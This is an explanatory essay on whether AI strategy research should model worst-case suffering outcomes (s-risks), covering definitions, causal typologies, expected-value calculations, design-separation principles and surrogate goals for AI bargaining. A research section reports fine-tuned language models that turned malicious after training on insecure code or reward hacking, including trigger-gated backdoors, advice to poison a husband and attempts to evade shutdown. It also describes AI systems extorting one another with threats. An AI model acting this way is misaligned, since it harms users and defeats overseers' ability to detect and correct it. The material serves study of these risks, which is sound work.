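# Should AI strategy research model worst-case suffering, and what are the ethics of doing so?

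## What counts as a worst-case suffering outcome, and what it means to model one

AI strategy is the study of how people should build, govern and use advanced artificial intelligence so that the long-run results are good. Much of the work concerns the risk that humanity dies out or loses control of its future. A smaller body of research concerns futures that some researchers consider worse than extinction, in which enormous numbers of beings (human, animal or artificial) suffer severely. The risk of such a future is called a suffering risk, or s-risk. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can study s-risks usefully, whether publishing the results is safe, and how much the subject should influence decisions about AI. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the words "s-risk" and "modelling" to mean different things.

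### Competing definitions

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the idea in a 2016 essay. Their original definition uses an absolute threshold. It covers events that would cause an astronomical amount of suffering, far exceeding everything humans and animals on Earth have suffered so far.

Max Daniel, then a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, introduced the idea to a wider audience in a 2017 talk, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk as *S-risks*. He kept the comparison with Earth's past and added a second one, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion to sort risks by scope (how many individuals an event affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). Daniel placed s-risks at the far end of both scales. He called them outcomes even worse than extinction, because extinction removes everything valuable while an s-risk also adds a great deal that is bad.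 To illustrate severity, he used the life of a chicken in a battery cage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has a related term, hyperexistential risk, for an AI outcome worse than everyone being killed quickly.

The institute's researchers later changed the definition to suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. A footnote in DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines expected suffering as the average across all possible futures, weighted by probability, counting only suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. This restriction matters because the universe might contain far more suffering that nobody here could ever affect.

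The choice between these definitions changes any probability that someone attaches to s-risks. Take some invented numbers. Suppose the future has a 90 per cent chance of containing almost no suffering, a 9 per cent chance of containing 1,000 times as much as Earth's whole past, and a 1 per cent chance of containing a million times as much. Under the 2016 definition the probability of an s-risk coming true is 10 per cent, since both bad futures vastly exceed the past. Now apply the relative definition. Expected suffering is

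0.09 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,090

in units of Earth's past, and the middle future holds about a tenth of that. The definition has no cut-off for "significant", so a reader who thinks a tenth falls short will answer 1 per cent. There is an odd side effect too. If the rarest future turns out to be ten times worse than first thought, the middle one drops to about a hundredth of the expected total, although nothing in it has changed. The comparison with extinction brings in values as well as quantities: if the middle future also contains a great deal of happiness, many people would prefer it to an empty universe and some would not.

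Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, while DiGiovanni judges the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. These claims may be compatible, because Daniel's concerns the whole class and DiGiovanni's only its extreme end. Neither comes with a number. Small changes in wording also change how much suffering counts as an s-risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), compares s-risks with all suffering in human history, which, read literally, leaves out all animal suffering. The 2016 wording is the easiest to apply, since it requires no forecast of the average future and no view on how much happiness makes up for a given amount of pain.

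### How s-risks overlap with extinction

An s-risk and an extinction risk (the risk that humanity dies out) can occur together, separately or not at all.

| | Humanity dies out | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Vast suffering** | An AI system kills everyone, then runs huge numbers of simulations whose inhabitants can suffer | People settle other planets and fill them with wildlife, along with the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure |
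| **No vast suffering** | An AI system kills everyone and builds nothing that can feel | An AI system keeps a small human population in comfort and never lets it grow |

The bottom right cell would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which covers anything that either destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. The top right cell is harder to classify because, as *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out, whether a scenario is an existential catastrophe depends on one's moral theory. Daniel asked his audience to imagine a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who believes the happiness outweighs the suffering could say humanity had fulfilled its potential, which would make this an s-risk but not an existential risk, while someone who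 believes nothing could outweigh the suffering would say the potential was lost. Althaus and Gloor counted a more lopsided future as an s-risk, one with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, or ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one.

The overlap has practical consequences. A shelter that helps people live through a pandemic lowers the chance of extinction but, to a first approximation, does nothing about what kind of future the survivors have. Knutsson therefore weighs astronomical suffering and extinction together with other disasters in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), because measures against one risk may increase another.

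### By-product, intention and nature

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorted the possible causes into three kinds, and later introductions have largely kept his scheme.

In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to reach some other goal. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, in which owners mostly wanted labour and permitted the misery that came with it. A future counterpart might be digital minds that do the computing work of a large civilisation, or simulations of whole worlds, run for research or forecasting, that are detailed enough for the creatures inside them to feel. Unlike the example of wildlife on other planets, both of these rest on the disputed premise that software can suffer.

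An agential s-risk is one that an intelligent being brings about deliberately. Retribution is a more common motive than cruelty, since few people want suffering for its own sake but many think wrongdoers deserve it. A dictator with lasting control over advanced technology could act on that belief indefinitely. Agential s-risks can also arise from threats. If two AI systems with conflicting goals bargain, one might threaten to create suffering that the other wants to prevent, then carry out the threat when the other refuses to give way.

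DiGiovanni also includes the near miss, an AI whose goals come close to human values but go wrong in a way that produces suffering rather than mere indifference. The argument is that most goals an AI could have don't refer to suffering, so most failed attempts to give it human values would leave it indifferent. An attempt that nearly succeeds produces an AI whose goals give suffering significant weight, and one further error can then make it increase suffering instead of reducing it. OpenAI researchers ran into a low-stakes version in 2019, when a bug caused a language model to maximise outputs that people rated badly, which they had meant to train it to avoid.

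Natural s-risks arise without any agent causing them. Many planets may support life but no technology, and animals there might suffer much as wild animals do on Earth. Civilisations that could eventually help these animals might stay away or never take an interest. If humanity's descendants settled space, they could relieve that suffering, but they would also control the resources to cause far more.

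The distinction between the first two kinds is less clear than the labels suggest. Daniel told his audience that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the worry, and he listed conflict among the routes that do not require it. DiGiovanni classifies conflict as an agential s-risk. Both are describing the same event, since "agential" refers to the act and the motive may be only a wish to win a negotiation.

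### What people mean by modelling

Someone who proposes to "model" an s-risk might be proposing any of three activities, and the objections to them are different.

One way to model a worst-case outcome is to trace a causal pathway, a chain of events and decisions that ends in the outcome, each making the next possible or more likely. In an example from the literature on conflict between AI systems, rival companies train their systems separately. The systems acquire incompatible standards of what counts as a fair bargain, and each comes to control large resources. A dispute arises that the two standards would settle differently, bargaining fails, and one system carries out a threat. This pathway can be described without numbers. The purpose is to find a step that someone could prevent, for instance by persuading the companies to coordinate before they train anything.

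Another is estimating a probability. For a single pathway, the researcher multiplies the chance of the first link by the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the chain. Five links at one half each give 1/32, or about 3 per cent. For s-risks as a class, the researcher combines many pathways, and each one added raises the total. Twenty independent pathways at 1 per cent each give 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about an 18 per cent chance that at least one occurs. These estimates are hard to trust because most of the links have no observed frequencies, pathways that share a cause are not independent, and any list of pathways is probably incomplete.

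The third activity is writing a vivid scenario, with characters, a setting and particular events. Daniel opened his talk with one from the television series *Black Mirror*. A technician wants a copied human mind to run a household, and when it refuses, he speeds up its experience of time so that it endures months of isolation while he waits a few seconds. Daniel then said that this was virtually certain never to happen in that form, and later that it was not an s-risk because it involved a single victim. He used the story to make the points that artificial minds might suffer and that a person can cause severe suffering without wanting it for its own sake, not as evidence of how likely such outcomes are.

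Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to happen exactly as described. It also makes the scenario easier to remember, and people tend to treat the example that comes to mind most easily as more typical than it is. Psychologists call this availability bias. In the typology at the Center for Reducing Suffering, Baumann gives it as his reason for sketching many scenarios in a few lines each instead of developing any at length.

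So a person can coherently accept one of these activities and reject another. Baumann (2019), in *Risk factors for s-risks*, called the study of individual scenarios highly speculative and proposed looking for risk factors, conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe whatever the exact route. The approach is modelled on medicine, where a doctor can recommend exercise without predicting which disease it will prevent. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, lists candidates including narrow moral concern, vengefulness in powerful people, and escalating conflict. He thinks that these probably compound one another, so that the worst dangers lie where several coincide, and that people can stay well away from such combinations without understanding them in detail. This is still a simplified form of causal modelling. The statement that polarisation raises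 the risk of mass suffering, for example, is a causal claim that leaves out most of the intermediate steps. Writers who reject scenarios as speculative still face the question of whether such a claim can be defended without filling in those steps.

### From one essay to a small field

In their 2016 essay, Althaus and Gloor credited Brian Tomasik's 2013 writing with essentially coining the term. When Daniel spoke in 2017, the only organisation he knew of within effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources) that explicitly focused on s-risks was his employer, the Foundational Research Institute. Now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, it concentrates on s-risks from AI, and one of its main areas is technical work on preventing conflict between AI systems. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Baumann's typology, studies both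 the ethics of prioritising suffering and practical ways to reduce s-risks. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, lists both as key organisations.

The subject has gained a modest place in general accounts of AI risk. Grey and Segerie cover it in an optional note of a few paragraphs. In July 2026, the 80,000 Hours website listed s-risks as an "emerging priority", alongside gradual disempowerment and the moral status of digital minds. It listed problems such as loss of control, engineered pandemics and factory farming separately, as core problems.

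The best recent survey of AI safety leaders doesn't settle how they rank worst-case suffering. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. Respondents rated whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the strongest support, with 43 of the 59 wanting more and a mean score of +0.78. Work on "better futures", which aims to improve the quality of the future beyond survival, scored +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern, scored −0.14, almost entirely because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2032 wanted fewer resources for it.

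The published text of the questions doesn't mention suffering outcomes. The main question on risk asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and the median answer was 25 per cent. A respondent who feared a painless extinction and one who feared endless misery under AI rule could have given the same figure. The nearest topics were better futures and digital sentience. Respondents could have counted s-risks under either, but the results wouldn't show it. The sample is also narrow, since the organisers chose the guests. The organisers had also recommended some memos that argued for more work on human takeover, although they believe many people answered before reading them. The survey shows that these leaders want more attention for dangers other than extinction, but not whether they had s-risks in mind.

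Four positions recur in the dispute. Some researchers would make s-risks a priority of AI strategy because they think the stakes are enormous and few people work on them. Others would treat avoiding mass suffering as one design constraint among several, requiring AI systems to fail safely, without otherwise changing their plans. A third group would spend little effort on the subject because they consider it too speculative to guide action and likely to draw effort away from more probable disasters. A fourth would keep the research private because publishing it might help or tempt someone to cause the outcome it describes. The first and last positions are compatible because a group can make s-risks its main work and share its most detailed results only with people it trusts.

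## The case for modelling these outcomes in AI strategy

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that s-risks pass three tests for whether a risk merits work: the outcome must be severe, it must have a reasonable probability, and someone must be able to make it less likely or less bad. Other advocates of the research make much the same case.

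Sotala and Gloor argue that if a life can be worse than no life, a civilisation full of such lives can be worse than no civilisation. In a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. They note that these answers were predictions, but where euthanasia is legal, some people do choose death over living on in bad health. By one published estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, so a future in which only a small fraction were miserable could contain far more suffering than Earth's entire past.

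People can accept this case without believing that suffering matters more than happiness. A classical utilitarian, who counts the two equally, might accept a great deal of misery in exchange for even more happiness, but would still want to avoid a future in which misery outweighs happiness. Someone who thinks in terms of rights would object to minds suffering with no way out. DiGiovanni adds an argument from moral uncertainty. People disagree about what makes a future good but mostly agree that extreme suffering is bad, so a person unsure which moral view is right has reason to favour work that is good on nearly all of them. He notes the standard reply that the same uncertainty is a reason to keep humanity alive, so that later generations can work out what matters. He answers that s-risks tend to occur in futures where human values already no longer determine what happens, so survival alone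 would not let later generations act on their conclusions.

The advocates claim less about probability. In an introduction for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Baumann argues only that the chance of such an outcome is not negligible. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor base their case on there being many routes to one, each of which may be unlikely on its own.

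They give more weight to neglect, which they attribute partly to psychology. Thinking about vast misery every day is demoralising. Extinction threatens one's own family, while the victims of an s-risk may be distant in time and unlike us, so they arouse less sympathy. In a field with few workers, the most useful projects are less likely to have been done. DiGiovanni cautions that people with other motives may already be doing some of the most useful work. Many people trying to reduce political polarisation, for example, have never heard of s-risks.

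### Is the worst easier to avoid than the best is to reach?

Althaus and Gloor compare creating a very good future to hitting a bull's-eye, because many things have to go right together, whereas avoiding the worst outcomes leaves a wide range of acceptable results. To use invented numbers, if a flourishing future depends on ten independent conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is about 35 per cent. Making one of them certain raises that only to about 39 per cent. But if a pathway to an s-risk has five necessary steps, preventing any one of them closes that pathway.

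The claim that the worst is easier to avoid is in tension with what the same authors say about probability. If s-risks are fairly likely because many routes lead to them, closing one route won't achieve much. In the earlier example of twenty independent routes at 1 per cent each, closing one lowers the overall chance only from 18.2 to 17.4 per cent. The claim therefore depends on the routes having something in common that people can change. DiGiovanni explicitly takes as a premise that a relatively small set of factors accounts for much of expected future suffering, and that people alive now have some influence over those factors.

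He thinks AI may be such a factor. Alignment, making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, may be very hard to complete. Preventing s-risks might require only parts of it, such as ensuring that a system isn't spiteful and doesn't handle disputes recklessly. Someone who expects alignment to fail could still try to influence what kind of misaligned system results. Another of his reasons is that a few early decisions may have lasting effects. If the first powerful AI systems can protect their own goals from later change, developers could have a lasting effect by keeping certain goals out of them now, without having to predict the following centuries in detail.

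### A break-even sum

The advocates' three considerations can be put into one calculation. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose extinction has a probability of 10 per cent, and one unit of work (a researcher's year, say) removes 1 per cent of that risk. Suppose an s-risk has a probability of 0.1 per cent, and the same unit of work removes 5 per cent of it, because the field is small and the easy projects are still undone. The work lowers the probability of extinction by

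0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

and the probability of the s-risk by

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005.

The first number is 20 times the second, so the s-risk work is the better use of the year only if the s-risk is more than 20 times as bad as extinction. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the invented numbers | How many times as bad as extinction the s-risk must be |
|---|---|
| No change | 20 |
| Extinction has a probability of 50%, up from 10% | 100 |
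| A unit of work removes 0.1% of the extinction risk, down from 1% | 2 |
| The s-risk has a probability of 1%, up from 0.1% | 2 |
| The s-risk has a probability of 0.001%, down from 0.1% | 2,000 |
| A unit of work removes 1% of the s-risk, down from 5% | 100 |

The last row shows roughly what would happen as the field grew and the easy projects ran out. Neglect can justify moving some people into the field, but the justification weakens as they arrive. The calculation also assumes that the work helps. If the work had a 60 per cent chance of lowering the s-risk by 5 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 5 per cent, the average reduction would be 1 per cent and the required multiple would again be 100. At even odds the average reduction would be zero, so no multiple would be high enough.

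Whether 20 is a high bar depends on how much someone values the future that extinction would prevent. Call the value of a good future G and the badness of an s-risk S, both measured against an empty universe. Extinction loses G. An s-risk that replaces the good future loses G and adds S, so it is (G + S)/G times as bad. Classical utilitarians give suffering and happiness equal weight, so if the two futures are equal in size and intensity, S equals G and the ratio is 2. For the ratio to reach 20, S must be 19 times G. This could be true for someone who gives a unit of suffering 19 times the weight of a unit of happiness, or who believes that the worst futures would be much larger or more intense than the best ones. The ratio also easily reaches 20 for people who see no value in creating new happy lives, because for them G is small.

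On these numbers, the case for s-risk work depends on giving suffering extra weight, or on an unusually pessimistic view of how bad things could get. With an s-risk probability of 1 per cent it would not, since a classical utilitarian would then just break even. Sotala and Gloor put the probability much higher, describing it as comparable to that of extinction. At 10 per cent for each, the s-risk would have to be only a fifth as bad. But they use the absolute definition, and they accept that it covers some futures less bad than extinction. DiGiovanni's much lower estimate is for the worst s-risks only. The probability and severity used in this sum have to come from the same set of outcomes, so a high probability for the broad class cannot be combined with the severity of its worst members. Critics of the field separately question whether very small probabilities should guide decisions at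 all.

### Keeping a design away from its own opposite

Another argument for studying these outcomes requires only the belief that some outcomes are worse than extinction, without giving special weight to suffering. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky proposed the design principle that an AI system should be far from any design whose failure would be worse than everyone dying quickly. By "far" he means that turning one design into the other should take many separate changes rather than one mistake.

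His main example is a system that contains an exact description of human values, in the form of a function V that scores every possible future. Suppose V gives a flourishing world +100, extinction 0 and a world of endless misery −1,000 (the scores are invented for illustration). The system looks for the future with the highest score, which is the outcome its designers want. If one error reverses the sign, the system maximises −V, so misery scores +1,000, extinction still scores 0 and flourishing scores −100. The system then seeks the worst future, and it can identify that future because its designers specified human values so carefully.

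By contrast, a system built to make paperclips, the field's stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, would try to have as few paperclips as possible if the sign of its goal flipped. It might kill everyone with or without the flip, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive and suffering, because suffering is not part of its goal.

The problem can also come from outside the system. If an AI protects V and other agents can extort it, their most effective threat is the outcome that scores lowest under V. An extortionist could use a stored description of the worst outcome to choose what to threaten.

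Yudkowsky considers and rejects a repair in which the designers add a decoy to the goal, a harmless event that the system scores as worse than anything else. His example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. If the goal's sign flipped, the system would fill the universe with such papers, and an extortionist would threaten to print them. But a capable system could infer that nobody has any reason to print the papers except that its own goal forbids them. The simplest way to prevent the event would then be to build a successor without the decoy, which would expose V again. A decoy that would sometimes occur naturally might survive this reasoning, but the designers would have to give it enough weight to distract a reversed system without making the working system devote all its effort to preventing it.

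His preferred solution is to leave the information out. An early system could carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved, without a complete account of what people value. People labelling examples for it can give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". A reversed system would then have no reason to prefer misery to death. He admits that a system might still work out the difference in other ways.

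Yudkowsky thinks designers can't apply the same principle to extinction, because any system powerful enough to save the world is one error away from being able to destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34. Engineers can only try to prevent the error. Far fewer systems would produce a fate worse than death, because few goals single out suffering, so designers can stay away from all of them. They also don't have to estimate the probability, because even a small chance of a terrible outcome justifies a precaution that takes little effort.

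The principle may have significant drawbacks, though. Yudkowsky concludes that an early system should not try to learn human values in general, which rules out one of the main approaches to alignment. He wrote this in 2017, and developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, including detailed accounts of what people most dread, so they can't realistically keep that knowledge out of a model. They may still control whether the training rewards distinguish death from fates worse than death, since a model can contain knowledge of what people fear without having a goal defined by it. The principle's practical value depends on how separate knowledge and goals are inside a modern model, which is an open question.

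Sotala and Gloor take up the principle and add a related safeguard, a simpler and less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if a system's main goal fails some safety check. They warn against making the fallback goal "reduce suffering", because a rival AI could then create suffering to coerce the system.

In 2019, a reversed sign made an OpenAI training process favour text that people disliked, according to a report by Ziegler and colleagues that DiGiovanni cites. The bug shows that skilled engineers can make this mistake. It gives little idea of how often such a bug would survive in a powerful system, because it affected an experimental text generator that its developers could simply retrain.

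### An appeal to alignment researchers

Applying a principle like this takes people who understand how advanced AI systems work, and Gloor has admitted that the people who started the field were not chosen for that knowledge. They took up s-risks because the outcomes would be overwhelmingly bad by their values, before they knew whether anyone could do much about them. He has therefore asked alignment researchers, especially those who like to think about the whole course of AI development, to give s-risks some of their attention. They would be the first to notice when a safeguard became practical, and he thinks some useful work may have to wait until researchers know more about what the most powerful systems will look like.

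He doesn't think alignment research already covers this work. Partial progress on alignment could produce more near misses, and it is hard to tell whether ordinary alignment research increases or reduces s-risks overall. He proposes a combined programme that aims at successful alignment and includes targeted safeguards against the worst failures. People who don't share his values could support it as a reasonable precaution on behalf of those who do.

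### What the research has produced

In its early years, the field produced mainly essays and theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk now also runs experiments on language models. These allow a more concrete test of the case for modelling s-risks, because we can ask whether each result required such modelling.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in a 2025 paper. They fine-tuned language models, which means training finished models further, on a small set of examples in which the model wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the models sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the paper among its outputs on its *Research* page.

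In a control experiment, the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. So the code alone was not the cause, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. In another experiment, they trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The bad behaviour appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know about it would miss the behaviour. The models also sometimes behaved well, and in the version later published in *Nature*, the team put the rate of misaligned answers at up to 50 per cent.

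Later experiments showed that the training examples don't have to be harmful. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Mia Taylor and colleagues collected over a thousand examples of this on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. After training on them, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. In another study, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on average after training only on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture.

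These results bear on the argument about distance between designs because they give some reason to doubt that failed attempts at alignment usually leave a system indifferent to people, which most of the early literature assumed was the probable outcome. The models moved towards something recognisably malicious, apparently because ordinary training had already given them a villainous character they could adopt. However, giving malicious answers to test questions is very different from having a stable goal of causing harm.

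Concern about s-risks helped put some of the researchers in a position to make the discovery, but someone fine-tuning models for ordinary safety reasons would probably have made it before long. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* says that the centre's interest in malicious personas (a persona is a cluster of traits that a model displays together) motivated the work. Other evidence suggests that the discovery did not depend on modelling s-risks. The centre's *2025 Plans* describes personas as one of three contenders for a project that outsiders would understand and that would build ties with AI companies. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as especially likely, which makes it hard to reason backwards from preventing s-risks to a particular experiment. The original paper, a collaboration with researchers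 elsewhere, calls the result surprising, which is not how people usually describe something their model predicted.

### A remedy, and an experiment without results

Inoculation prompting followed from the same work. It is meant for training examples that teach something useful along with something undesirable. Before training, researchers add to each example an instruction to show the undesirable trait, then leave the instruction out when they test the model. Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with examples in which a model always answered in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

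The method has side effects. Later studies at the centre found that what a model learns can become conditional on any fixed instruction used in training, so the model shows the desired trait less when the instruction is missing. Varying the wording of the instruction across examples helped but brought back some of the unwanted trait. Prompts similar to the original can also bring out the unwanted trait. A 2026 variant pairs training examples known to be safe with different, innocuous prompts, which reduced the leakage to about the level of a model trained on clean data.

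Inoculation prompting would almost certainly exist without s-risk research, because AI companies have their own reasons to want models that don't pick up bad habits in training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that concurrent and follow-up work by Anthropic, a leading AI company, found that the method prevents reward hacking and the resulting misalignment.

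The experiments on spitefulness are much more closely connected to s-risks, because a spiteful AI might inflict suffering on purpose. The centre has studied whether training a model on constant-sum games makes it spiteful. In such a game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the reward doesn't distinguish between helping oneself and hurting the opponent. The model might learn to pursue its own score or to want the opponent to lose, and the difference would show only in a later situation where hurting someone brings no benefit. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, describes the general method, which is to start from the threat of deliberately inflicted suffering in a conflict between AI systems, identify the properties that would make a system more likely to take part, and measure them in present models.

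The Center on Long-Term Risk described its spitefulness work as unpublished in 2025, and *Summer Update 2026* (2026) does not list it among the centre's publications. So the experiment that most clearly came from modelling s-risks has no public result to assess. The centre has since decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, which would bring its experiments closer to its stated purpose.

### Safe Pareto improvements

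The strongest example of a contribution from the field is a theoretical one, the safe Pareto improvement. In economics, a Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that guarantees such an improvement, however they would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni attributes the framework to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), and one form of it, the surrogate goal, to Baumann (2018).

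A surrogate goal works like this (again the numbers are invented). System A demands resources worth 10 from system B and threatens to do something B regards as terrible, a loss of 100, which would cost A 5 to carry out. B gives in 80 per cent of the time. On average A gains

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7

and B loses

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28.

Suppose that before any threat is made, B's designers give it a surrogate goal: to treat the deletion of some worthless file as seriously as the terrible act, and to give in equally often to threats against the file. If A threatens the file at the same cost to itself, A still gains 7 on average. B's designers lose only 8, since they don't care about the file, and nobody suffers when bargaining fails. The designers don't need to know that B gives in 80 per cent of the time. If the rate were 50 or 95 per cent, A would still do as well by threatening the file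 as by threatening the terrible act, and B would still do better with the surrogate goal.

B must give in to threats against the file as often as to the original threat. Otherwise A would do worse and go back to the original threat. In a 2026 post, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers three other reasons a party might refuse: a party may make higher demands once failure does less damage, it may refuse in order to look aggressive, or the parties may disagree about which of several improvements to adopt. The centre also worries that early decisions in AI development could close off the option, for instance if a system makes a binding commitment that is incompatible with it.

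The centre held a workshop on proposals for AI companies in February 2026. It has since published a research agenda and begun testing whether current models would make such commitments. Progress is slow because few people work on the idea. As far as the centre's updates show, no company has yet announced that it will use it.

Surrogate goals might have been invented without research on s-risks, since economists have studied why bargaining fails for decades and anyone designing automated negotiators might want to limit the harm from failure. But most of that work is about how the parties can reach agreement, whereas surrogate goals change what happens to everyone else when they don't. Someone who has traced how a failed negotiation can lead to a carried-out threat would more naturally consider that problem than someone who only wants more deals to succeed. Of the results so far, this one depended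 most on thinking about s-risks, although it has not yet changed how anyone builds an AI system.

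## The case for giving them little or no room

Many people who know the arguments for s-risk research still think it deserves little or no place in AI strategy. Some doubt that s-risks are likely enough to plan for, or don't share the values that make them seem so important. Others distrust arguments that rest on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm, and worry that focusing on extreme suffering could harm people's judgement and the reputation of AI safety.

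### How likely are outcomes worse than extinction?

80,000 Hours guesses that the risk of outcomes worse than extinction is very low, "much lower than risks of human extinction", which is part of why it concentrates on extinction. It offers no calculation. It suggests that people would have strong incentives to prevent such outcomes, and that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. But it also acknowledges that factory farming and slavery are precedents for mass suffering, and that a flourishing future may require more things, such as justice and beauty, than a miserable one does.

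80,000 Hours doesn't extend this guess to the broader definition, which it accepts a large future might well meet. It also says the likelihood is hard to know because fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on the subject. Having so little research makes the estimate less reliable in both directions, so it is no reason to raise the number, though it is a reason to fund some research if the answer could change where people work. The guess also comes from a profile published in September 2022, before anyone had reported that training on insecure code could make a language model malicious.

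Other published figures are scarce. Aird (2020) collected dozens of estimates of existential risk in a database with headings for AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards, but not for s-risks. Some of the estimates probably include s-risks. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10 per cent for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 doesn't separate extinction from survival in misery.

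The database also suggests that such figures are unreliable. Its estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI range from 0.05 per cent, for a single pathway, to 50 per cent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called his own numbers "very made up" and said they would be different if someone asked him again. Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Far more people have studied this risk than have studied worst-case suffering, so estimates of worst-case suffering are probably even less reliable.

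The closest published estimates are for related questions. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not shrink, and 25 per cent if it shrinks to one. Such a government could be worse than extinction without causing suffering on the scale of an s-risk. Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, cites Brian Tomasik's 52 per cent confidence that advanced AI under human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Tomasik, whom Althaus and Gloor credit with the idea of s-risks, was thus almost undecided on whether achieving the main aim of AI safety would reduce suffering.

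Advocates answer that s-risks don't all depend on the same assumptions. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that a proof tomorrow that digital minds are impossible would do nothing about industrial animal farming or authoritarian rule. That is correct, but the combined probability of many routes is extremely sensitive to the probability of each step. Suppose there are twenty independent routes, each with five steps that must all happen. If every step has a probability of one half, the chance that at least one route is completed is about 47 per cent. If every step has a probability of one tenth, it is about 0.02 per cent. Counting routes doesn't show which figure is nearer the truth.

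Bates also argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that, because most models of AI catastrophe are chains, uncertainty about each link can produce an average that hides many cases in which the risk is tiny. For example, if each of three links is equally likely to have a probability of 10 per cent or 90 per cent, the average risk is 12.5 per cent. But in half of the possible combinations at least two links are weak, and the risk is below 1 per cent. A critic could fairly say that the risk is as likely as not to be negligible, while an advocate could fairly multiply the harm by 12.5 per cent to estimate the expected harm. Both would have reason to find out how strong the links are.

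A low probability isn't enough to rank s-risks below other threats. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a chapter on existential hazards, notes that likelihood is all one needs to know only if every threat is equally severe. How much worse than extinction an s-risk would be depends on one's values.

### What makes a future worth having

80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* argues that humanity's first priority should be to survive, because people can work on every other problem as long as civilisation exists. On this view, survivors could deal with s-risks later, if they are still in charge.

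Much recent writing on AI strategy also leaves little room for futures worse than nothing. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) contrasts his proposal to improve the futures in which humanity survives with the usual aim of avoiding futures of "roughly zero-value". He puts both extinction and takeover by misaligned AI in that category. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common view that the results of superintelligence are "effectively all-or-nothing" and depend on alignment alone. The paper rejects this view for leaving out many other problems. The view also excludes s-risks, because the worst outcome it allows for is one of no value.

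Althaus and Gloor reply that preventing extinction makes a future more likely without reliably making it better. Whether that matters depends on the weight a person gives to suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that survival leads to a wonderful future with a probability of 99 per cent and to an equally large and intense miserable one with a probability of 1 per cent. Give the wonderful future a value of 1 and the miserable one a value of −w, where w is the weight of suffering relative to happiness. The expected value of survival is then

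0.99 − 0.01w.

With w at 1, the value of survival is 0.98, so the danger of misery hardly affects it. With w at 50, the value falls to 0.49, and reducing that danger becomes a serious rival priority to preventing extinction. With w above 99, the value is negative. Two people who agree on every forecast could therefore disagree about whether survival is good on balance. Someone who gets a negative value need not want extinction, because the calculation leaves out the rights and wishes of the people who would die.

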